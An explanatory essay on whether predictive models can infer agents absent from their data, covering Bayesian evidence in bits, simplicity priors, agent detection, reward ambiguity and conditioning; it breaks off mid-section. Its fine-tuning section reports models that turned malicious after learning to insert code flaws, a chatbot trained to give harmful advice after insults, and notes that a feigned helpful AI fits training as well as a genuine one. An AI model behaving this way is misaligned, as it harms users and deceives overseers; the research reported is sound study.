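# Can a world model infer agents it has never observed? Counterfactual prediction, Occam's razor and deceived predictors

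## What does it mean to infer an agent that was never observed?

A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to observations, such as the next word of a document or the next frame from a camera. Language models, which chatbots are built on, start out as predictors of text. Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the word that followed.

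People wrote most of the text that these systems learn from, and what people write depends on what they know and want. Inferring unstated facts about an author therefore helps a system predict the text. This is harder when a user asks for the work of an author who isn't in the data, such as a scientist more capable than any who has published. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how people might use predictors safely, considers such requests as a way to obtain research that nobody has done yet. The predictor has no sample of that scientist's writing, so its answer has to come from a more general model of how texts arise.

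That picture is the world model, the part of a predictor that represents how the world works and so produces its predictions. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, define the term with planning in mind, as a model that takes a state of the world and an action and gives probabilities for the next state. They also note that, outside simple settings such as chess, a system does not have the true state of the world, so it uses its sensory inputs to build an internal stand-in, which they call a belief state. This holds for any use of the term "world model".

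Much of that stand-in consists of guesses at latent variables, which the data do not record directly but which help to explain the data. The author of an unsigned article is a latent variable, and so is the year it was written. The claim that a predictor infers an author can be fairly modest. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) looks for evidence that the model's internal state carries information about the author and that this information drives the words the model goes on to produce. A model can meet both conditions without resembling a person.

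Whether large language models work this way is partly conjecture. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several rival accounts, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics, or that it simulates one human author at a time and nothing else. The paper argues against the second account that human behaviour is not well defined without surroundings, so a capable predictor of someone's writing must also represent the world around the writer, in detail nearby and roughly further away. This argument is a reason to expect capable systems to have world models, but it is not based on measuring one.

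### What the camera lets in

A predictor gets information about the world only through the process that turns events into data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this process the predictor's "camera". A language model's camera is the whole process in which people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a program downloads part of it, filters remove much of that, and software splits the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains.

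A user can only ask what is probable given something the camera could record. For example, the user can ask what is probable given that a journal article announces a cure, but not given that the cure exists, because the camera records only the article, which would look the same if it were mistaken or dishonest.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that mathematically models how its data was selected. Each item in the dataset pairs a true statement with a separate variable for the fact that this statement, out of all the true ones, was collected. This matters for any archive of research, because journals print proofs that worked and seldom the failed attempts behind them. A predictor that ignored selection would therefore assign far too little probability to a mathematician's failing. The paper also treats most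 ordinary text as a record that somebody claimed something, and the truth of the claim as a latent variable to estimate.

The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training data come. Training tests a predictor against what came next only within that range. Knowing that a system learned to predict is therefore not enough reason to trust it outside the range. One also needs an account of how it reaches its predictions. Situations involving an agent missing from the data fall outside the range, but agents can be missing in quite different ways.

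### Three ways to be missing

In the mildest case, the unobserved agent is an unnamed author whose writing is in the training data. Andreas tested a small version of this with an imagined encyclopedia that had three types of writer: A-type writers hold one set of propositions to be true, B-type writers hold another, and O-type writers accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 unlabeled articles of ten propositions each, with one writer per article and equal shares of each type, and trained a small neural network to predict the text. Even without labels, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the writer's type in 98% of new articles. That state also drove the output. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

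Real text gives similar results. Andreas recounts an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

A chess player better than any on record has left no traces in the data, but the data include games by weaker players at many levels. A predictor can learn from these games how play changes as strength increases. To infer the stronger player, it must extend that trend, and how far the trend continues is uncertain.

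The hardest case is an agent with no examples of its kind in the data, such as a superhuman machine for a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on English text from before 1931, five years before Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers. Text that old may include stories about thinking machines, but none of it was written by one. A predictor could infer such a machine only by combining things the texts do convey, such as how calculation works and how clever people behave.

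It is hard to be sure that a model's training data leaves something out. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but their model still has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a model whose data was supposed to stop before the First World War. It traces the model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running serials that the library catalogue dates by their first year. Such leaks look rare. In a test of several historical models, none gave correct information about more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But these models are weak on history generally, and even the best versions of the 1913 model gave correct information about only about 20% of the events before the cutoff. The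 models may therefore contain some later information that the test didn't reveal.

### Weighing explanations in bits

Inferring an author from a text means comparing explanations of the text, and the rule for doing so is Bayes' rule. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, give it in its handiest form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses before an observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, a disease might affect 0.5% of people, and a test might detect 99% of cases but also give a positive result for 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but the disease is so rare that the odds are still only one to four. The same calculation applies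 to inferring an unusual author from a remarkable text.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Bits are convenient because we can add them instead of multiplying odds. In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, a hypothesis that starts at −30 bits and receives 5 bits of support ends up at −25 bits.

The toy encyclopedia illustrates the rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that the A and B propositions are equally numerous and do not overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An O-type writer spends half the time on B propositions, so any given A proposition is twice as probable from an A-type writer. Each A proposition is therefore one bit of evidence for A over O. If the two types are equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are 32 to 1 after five A propositions and 1,024 to 1 after a full article of ten. A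 perfect reasoner who saw five propositions would misidentify the writer only when an O-type writer happened to draw all five from A or all five from B, which happens in one article in 48. That is 97.9% accuracy, almost exactly what Andreas got from his network.

The prior odds in the encyclopedia come from counting articles, and each type of author wrote a third of them. A type that wrote nothing has a count of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no text could lead the predictor to infer such an author. To infer an unseen agent, a predictor must give it a nonzero probability before seeing any examples of it. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require every causal model their predictor could consider to start with a probability above zero.

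How much above zero? Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the usual answer to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham is remembered for the advice to keep only the simplest. A simplicity prior compromises between them. It keeps every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives each a weight of

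2^-K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis, that is, the shortest program that computes the probabilities the hypothesis gives to observations. Each additional bit of length halves the weight. If one hypothesis needs 300 bits and another 310, the longer one starts ten bits behind, and draws level only when the data are 1,024 times more probable under it. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of induction on this idea in 1964, and the prior of Bengio and colleagues likewise favours short descriptions exponentially. The theory is an ideal standard, since no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, and people also disagree about what ought to count as simple.

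Evidence and simplicity can now both be measured in bits. An observation that a hypothesis gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten bits of surprise under that hypothesis. The most probable hypothesis is the one with the lowest sum of program length and total surprise of the data. Adding an unseen agent therefore makes a hypothesis more probable only if it removes more bits of surprise than its description adds to the program. The stronger chess player may add few bits, if the program already contains a number for playing strength and only that number has to change. An agent of a new kind may require a lot of new code.

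### An archive that closes in 2015

Suppose a very capable predictor trains on an archive of scientific papers that ends with 2015. Someone then gives it the opening pages of a paper from outside the archive. The paper proves a theorem that no author in the archive could have proved, and the opening pages state the theorem and begin the proof. The predictor must continue from there.

The closing date, at least, is realistic. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a pair of models for each year from 1999 to 2024 on text available by that year, so that economists could test forecasts without letting the model see the future. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes another twelve English models, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. These models are too small to be expected to produce a new theorem, and some are no bigger than the smallest version of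 GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But a cutoff does affect what a model predicts. Levine and colleagues measured the surprise of short descriptions of historical events under their model, in bits per byte of text, and found that it rises after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around 1913 for their model, while the surprise under a modern model stayed flat across the centuries.

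The new paper's author is missing from the archive in more than one way. The opening pages are traces of the author, as an unsigned article is of its writer. The author's ability, like the chess player's, is greater than any on record. The author may also, as far as the pages show, belong to a kind that the archive doesn't contain.

The predictor does not have to settle on a single author before it continues. In the scheme that Rathmanner and Hutter set out, each hypothesis gives its own probabilities for what comes next, and the prediction is the average of these, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is after the opening pages:

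P(next words | opening) = sum over hypotheses h of P(next words | opening, h) × P(h | opening)

If the model puts 90% of the weight on a source that would complete the proof and 10% on one that would not, about one continuation in ten will read as the second source would have written it. The weights determine what the user gets, and we can't check them against any paper in the archive. A gifted mathematician is the natural candidate for the source, but other sources could produce the same opening pages. Which source would get most of the weight, and would the rest of the paper then be what an honest expert would have written?

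## What evidence would point to an unseen agent?

Scientists often infer causes that nobody has observed, and most of those causes are not agents. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. He sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the night he received the letter, in September 1846. A random guess along the band of sky in which the planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries.

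Mercury's orbit also showed a discrepancy, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed a similar explanation, that another planet or a group of asteroids orbited even nearer the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a small object cross the Sun that year, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet that he named Vulcan. Decades of searching failed to confirm it. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

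The reasoning from the orbit was much the same in both cases. Each proposed planet explained a discrepancy by adding a few numbers for its mass and path. But astronomers could also check for Neptune independently of Uranus's orbit, and they found it. Mercury's discrepancy came from an error in the law of gravity that nobody had yet corrected. Bayes' rule ranks only the hypotheses being compared, so a false one can win by a wide margin when the true one is missing. A predictor that infers an author for an unfamiliar paper runs the same risk. The inferred author may explain the text very well, but the predictor usually has no independent way to check that the author exists, as Galle did for Neptune with his telescope.

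### Agents and devices

Neptune's pull on Uranus depended on mass and distance, regardless of its effect on Uranus, so it could be predicted from physics alone. Other things are easier to predict from what they seem to be trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these two approaches the physical stance and the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the stances into a calculation. Some of its examples show the idea without mathematics. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't help, because one must still explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. For the network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than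 the mechanical description, which is an enormous list of numbers.

The calculation starts with a system that receives inputs and returns outputs. A "device" is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next output based on the history so far. Each possible device assigns some probability to the outputs an observer recorded, and M_d is the weighted average of these probabilities over all devices.

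Agents need an extra step. For each possible goal, the method computes the best action in every situation. It then assumes that the system takes a best action most of the time and makes errors at some unknown rate. Averaging over error rates and goals gives the probability of the same outputs under the agent description, M_g. If agents and devices start with equal weight, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

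Orseau and colleagues tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter steered a triangle along chosen paths. Each possible agent wanted to reach a balloon. Each possible device's move depended only on the cell in front and the previous move. The table gives the surprise of each path, in bits, when the triangle is described as an agent and as a device. The description with the lower number predicts the path better.

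| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another (agents may change goals) | 93 | 44 |
| The same path (agents may not change goals) | 93 | 133 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

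The inefficient path to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction rule would seldom get there. For the path with a change of direction, the result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. The device description is 40 bits shorter than the agent description if agents must keep one goal, but 49 bits longer if they may switch. On the random path, the method gives a 92% probability to a device, but this only compares a device with an agent, and both explain the path poorly. Pure chance, as a separate hypothesis, would have needed exactly 200 bits, fewer than either description.

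### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise definitions that rely only on what a system in fact does. The rock blocks the water, as something that wanted to stop it would, but nobody would call the rock an agent. The paper also points out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice produces too little behaviour for any description to compress.

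The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it 30%. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depended on the consequences.

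Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such tests correctly identifies the agents and their goals, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Every agent must act optimally in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change each causal relationship in a way that the agent learns about. The procedure also merges agents who share a goal into one, so it could not distinguish a lone author from a team with the same goal.

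Under the definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a program that has finished learning is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is.

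As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, these answers depend on where one draws the system's boundary and which variables one includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of agency in general. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective property that one can measure, and that a score for it measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This matters little for prediction, since a predictor needs only the description that fits best. The lack of experiments is a bigger problem, because a predictor trained on an archive cannot run a test such as moving the cheese and has to rely on whatever changes of circumstance the data happen to contain.

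### Twenty moves on a grid

An example with invented numbers shows how such a change can matter. A marker makes 20 moves on a grid of 64 cells, with four options at each move. If it moves at random, each move has a probability of one in four, which is two bits of surprise, so the 20 moves total 40 bits. The program for random movement is short enough to ignore.

Now suppose that the marker is heading for a particular cell. A program that plans routes takes 12 bits, and picking out one of 64 cells as the goal takes another 6. The program gives each observed move a probability of about 81%, which is 0.3 bits of surprise. The total is

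12 + 6 + (20 × 0.3) = 24 bits

The goal-seeker explanation takes 16 fewer bits than random movement, which gives odds of about 65,000 to 1 in its favor. But this requires a fairly long record. After ten moves, random movement still takes fewer bits, 20 to the goal-seeker's 21, and the goal-seeker takes fewer only from the eleventh move.

But the rule "move towards this cell" fits the same 20 moves just as well. It needs no route planning, so its program might take only 10 bits, two fewer than the goal-seeker's. The moves so far are strong evidence that the movement isn't random, but they are no evidence that it involves planning.

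Then an obstacle appears between the marker and the cell. The rule still assigns 81% probability to the move straight ahead and splits the rest equally among the other three moves, so each of those adds about four bits to its total. If the marker takes three steps around the obstacle, none of them towards the cell, the rule's total rises by 12 bits and the planner's by 0.9. The planner goes from two bits behind to nine ahead, which is odds of about 500 to 1 in its favour.

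A longer rule could cover walls, but a locked door or a moving obstacle would then require more clauses, while the planner's program would stay the same length. A single goal that accounts for many different reactions suggests an agent. The obstacle serves as an experiment in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because it changes the effects of the marker's moves. A mathematical archive could contain similar accidents, such as when an author learns that a lemma is false and proves the same theorem another way.

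The planner's advantage over a device description is limited. Orseau and colleagues point out that a simplicity prior over all programs includes programs that contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a general planning routine, however long the record grows. They suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which weakens this limit. The grid example already has the limit built in, since the 12 bits cover the planner and the agent is one more program in the comparison.

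### Opposite goals, same behaviour

After the detour, the best explanation of the marker's moves is a competent planner that wants to reach the cell. But a planner that wants to stay away from the cell, and always chooses the worst move for that goal, would explain every move equally well. This second explanation sounds absurd, but it is hard to say what rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot rule it out, and that a preference for simplicity does not help much. They assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The policy comes from two hidden parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy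 π, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π and wants to find their reward function R. Without further assumptions, R could be any reward function, because each one is compatible with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. So whatever an assistant does to serve the person's wishes, there is some reward function, consistent with everything it has seen, under which its performance is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

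Planners that ignore rewards look contrived, so one might expect a simplicity prior to remove them. The proof that it does not is short. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that produces the policy. Applying the one to the other gives the policy itself, and the instruction to do so is brief, so a program for the policy is barely longer than the simplest pair. From the policy, other brief instructions build pairs that tell us nothing about the person:

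- a person who wants nothing, with a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward;
- a person who wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what the policy prescribes, and who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the same person with both parts reversed, who hates doing what the policy prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest reward.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits and each brief instruction takes 10. Adding one instruction to extract the policy and another to rebuild it as a person who wants nothing gives a pair of about 1,020 bits. The difference stays at about 20 bits however complicated the person is.

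Both parts of the correct pair can also be reversed. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add only a few bits of complexity. More data can't distinguish the pairs either, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Every likelihood ratio between them is therefore one, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

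Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than these empty ones, so that a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer. They argue that human biases take a lot of information to describe, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple way to separate wishes from mistakes. These reasons are weaker than the proof. If people's brains contain something like goals and planning, the correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. A simplicity prior would then favour it, though only by the few bits that separate it from its reversed twin.

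Another objection is that the argument proves too much. A physical theory combines laws with starting conditions, and one can always replace it with empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists have not given up on simplicity. The comparison has some force, but the choice of split doesn't matter for forecasting physical events, because every split gives the same forecasts. It matters when someone keeps one part and changes the other. For example, a machine that serves a person keeps the reward function and replaces the person's planner with a better one. If it has the reversed pair, it will work as hard as it can against what the person wants.

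Most replies therefore accept the theorem and add an assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes that a person observed performing many tasks could still be minimising the reward, so it assumes that the planner is close to optimal, which excludes the reversed pair. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that such an assumption is necessary because a planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the policy, and the extra information has to come from elsewhere. The paper assumes that preferences can be inferred from behaviour once the planner is known, but even then the answer may not be unique. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how ambiguous the reward remains under each standard model of planning,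 and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong.

Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice in a poker game against Bob, who is playing with great confidence. Only four tens could beat her hand, and she doesn't fold. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has them. She acts the same way in both cases, but a program for the first Alice would estimate her chances from the cards, and a program for the second would estimate them from Bob's behaviour. Reading the program could show which motive she has, if we know what its internal variables stand for.

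### Knowing that someone is there

The 16 bits in the grid example are evidence for a goal-seeker over chance, but they barely distinguish a marker that wants to reach the cell from its reversed twin. A world model can therefore infer that an agent exists without being able to infer what it wants.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores one bit per choice, and one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because avoiding the cheese every time is as unlikely to happen by chance as reaching it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse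 a negative score, but that would again assume that the planner is competent.

The ambiguity is harmless when predicting more of the same behaviour, but it matters when a user asks for an agent more capable than the one in the data. The obvious method is to keep the inferred goal and improve the planning. This gives a stronger chess player under the ordinary explanation of the player's games, but under the reversed explanation, in which the player is trying to lose and plans badly, it gives a player who is very good at losing.

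An agent's beliefs may be just as hard to recover as its goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what result the system is trying to maximise and that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on ordinary patients. The system then meets patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Two possible internal models agree exactly on all the earlier data but differ on these patients. One gives the first treatment a 20% success rate and the second 80%, while the other gives the first 80% and the second 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can sometimes rule out some choices in a new setting, and that this is more likely when the new circumstances were common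 in the old data.

The paper that reaches the predictor from outside its archive is also much better evidence of what its author can do than of what its author wants. A correct start to a difficult proof is very unlikely to arise by chance, and unlikely to come from an author who only imitates the style of mathematics, so it is good evidence of someone, or something, able to prove theorems. But anyone who needed a convincing proof, for any purpose, could have written the same pages.

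## How can a predictor be led to model an expert it has never met?

The user in the archive example wants the rest of the proof as an honest expert would write it. A predictor has no setting for "honest expert", so the user can only give it more to read and rely on what it infers. Statisticians call this conditioning, which means asking what is probable given an observation.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* breaks the process into three steps. The user supplies an observation, the predictor infers which hidden states of the world most likely produced it, and then it predicts what those states would produce next. Suppose the observation is a note that a researcher has started a project, and the user asks for the report published a year later. The predictor has to estimate what the researcher did during that year, even if neither document records it.

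A predictor can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there today. Similarly, a finished theorem is evidence about its author's education and colleagues, and about the year the author worked.

What the predictor infers depends on the information it already has. The paper's example is a report that its first author, Evan Hubinger, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of researchers leave each year to be near their families, and that the chance of an earthquake bad enough to drive them out is 0.1%. The family explanation is then 30 times as likely as the earthquake. But Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, and a predictor with that information might put the family explanation at 0.01%. The earthquake is then 10 times as likely, and the predictor's next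 page may describe a ruined city instead of the story the user had in mind.

As with the article that announced a cure, the user can condition only on observations, which someone may have faked, and not on facts. The paper describes a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera records the same image as before. With the archive, the user can add a university address, a journal's acceptance letter or praise from a well-known mathematician. Each detail makes some explanations less probable, but none lets the user directly specify that the expert exists and the proof is correct.

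### A heading that changed the answer

The simplest way to supply an observation is a prompt, the text a model is given to continue. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports early trials with GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models that is now long out of date. In one trial, the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution and discussed what one might involve. This was a sensible prediction, because a real document with that title would probably not have contained a solution either.

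The researchers then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, where ARC stands for the Alignment Research Center. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, and began to outline one. The heading had made a serious attempt more likely, or at least a document that claimed to be one. The excerpt in the paper doesn't name any actual method, and it doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

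Two samples are weak evidence, although each was the researchers' first try. They had dropped an earlier example, which used a future date instead of the institution's name, after more tests made them doubt that the date had any effect. OpenAI had also trained this model further on human feedback, so it was no longer purely a text predictor.

*Simulators* (2022), published a few months earlier by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is the best-known statement of the idea that a few words can make a model write as a particular kind of author. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops, whether it contains a person or a rock, and don't share the person's goals. janus calls the model a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra", which appear and disappear as the prompt changes. A good predictor can therefore simulate agents with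 any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability.

janus also argues that such characters need not come from the training data. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in training, but language lets a writer combine familiar words into the description of somebody new. Nor does the best author in the data set a limit. The essay cites the Decision Transformer, a system that learned from random sequences of actions and could still produce successful ones. That example is encouraging for the archive, but only up to a point. Random sequences can contain every step of a good one, in the wrong order, while an archive of ordinary papers may lack some of the ideas that an extraordinary proof needs.

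According to the essay, asking for a finished solution from the distant future has a practical drawback. A published article presents its result in a different order from the one in which anyone would discover it, so a model of limited power that writes the article from the first line must commit to an answer before it has done the work. It may do better if the prompt leads it to predict someone working on the problem. For the archive, this suggests that it might be better to ask for an expert's notebook than for the expert's paper.

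### Labels that say where a text came from

A heading is weak evidence of who wrote a document, because anyone can type one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes that developers label every training document with its web address and date. A user could then ask for a document with a particular label.

Several groups have tried parts of this. Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues added timestamps to a model's training in 2022, according to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025). The fullest test with web addresses is *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), by Gao, Wettig and colleagues. They put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then answered 54.7% of the questions correctly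 on a test of everyday knowledge. Its score rose to 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and fell to 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

The trivia site is real, but Gao and colleagues also invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, to suit each of ten tests. These raised the average score by only 0.5 percentage points, and by 0.1 in a model trained without labels. Further experiments, which replaced the addresses with meaningless codes during training, showed that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This may explain the small gain. An invented site has no such group of documents, and neither does an expert who never published anything, so the model has only the words in the label to go on.

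How the labels work is still unclear. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also finds that models trained with labels are easier to steer, but cannot explain why web addresses improve training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a drawback in models trained on artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers controlled. The models that had labels in training were worse at inferring the hidden source from a short text. Presumably a model learns less about inferring the source when a label already supplies it. This is a problem for the archive, since the new paper may arrive without a label that anyone can trust.

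A label is evidence of a document's source, and its strength depends on how often labels are wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand documents from elsewhere carried a leading journal's label by mistake. The label could then multiply the odds that a paper came from the journal by at most 1,000, or about ten bits. If the two sources started out equally probable and the text was a million times more typical of a parody site, the parody site would still be at least 1,000 times more likely to be the source. Luo and colleagues found labelling mistakes in the library catalogue that dated long-running serials by their first year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training, and keep invented ones for when they use the model.

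### Fine-tuning and the choice of a character

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, can supply far more evidence than fits in a prompt. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, a small, otherwise weak model improved significantly after fine-tuning on text from the period. Similarly, a developer could fine-tune a model on everything a few great mathematicians wrote, and then ask it to write more.

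That still requires the right kind of text. When nobody has any, a developer can let the model write and score the results, then train it to produce text that scores higher. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. With this penalty the best possible result of the training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a proof by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues that this amounts to Bayesian inference. The original model is the prior, and the score acts as the evidence. If β is 1, a text that scores two points more than another gains on it by a factor of about 7.4, or nearly three bits. As β approaches zero, the evidence becomes overwhelming and only the highest-scoring texts remain.

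A score doesn't determine what kind of author the model ends up predicting. If a developer rewards helpful answers, a helpful AI system and one that pretends to be helpful fit the training equally well.

Modern chatbots are made with this kind of later training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose that a model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters. On their account, later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers the user. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, because some characters would be more likely than others to give that answer to that request.

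This explains some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Models that learned to slip security flaws into code users had requested also gave answers in unrelated conversations that expressed a wish to harm people. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, this broader change disappeared, because the same code was now evidence of obedience instead of malice. Researchers also trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin's replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German. A description alone can therefore be enough to produce a character, at least when the character does something the model can already do.

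Some evidence also comes from the models' internal activity. Anthropic reports a pattern that goes with Assistant-like behaviour and lies close to the patterns for helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues add that this pattern exists before the later training starts.

Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning. In one of their tests, a user promises to give the Assistant a harmless dice problem if a coin lands heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before fine-tuning typically gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected the fine-tuned model's prediction of the toss, even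 though the Assistant was neither tossing the coin nor writing the message.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports another kind of leak. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people, all on request. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Writing a story about a saboteur is weak evidence that the writer is one, so a predictor that weighed the evidence correctly would not have changed its model of the Assistant this much. *Story Imprinting* says the result may conflict with the persona selection model. Characters had more influence on the Assistant if they resembled it or came from elite universities.

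It also matters which layers fine-tuning changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models to show an unsafe character and measured how far it carried over to new situations. The character's presence in new situations rose more steeply with its presence in familiar ones when training altered only the early layers. Bayes' rule has no counterpart to this effect, because the evidence is the same whichever layers change. Fine-tuning can resemble conditioning closely enough to be useful, but a model fine-tuned on great mathematicians may pick up more than their mathematics, and the changes may affect characters other than the intended one.

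### A later date or an altered present

The obvious condition to use with the archive is a later date. If no author up to 2015 could have proved the theorem, the user might label the paper "2040" and hope that the predictor infers how mathematics would have developed by then.

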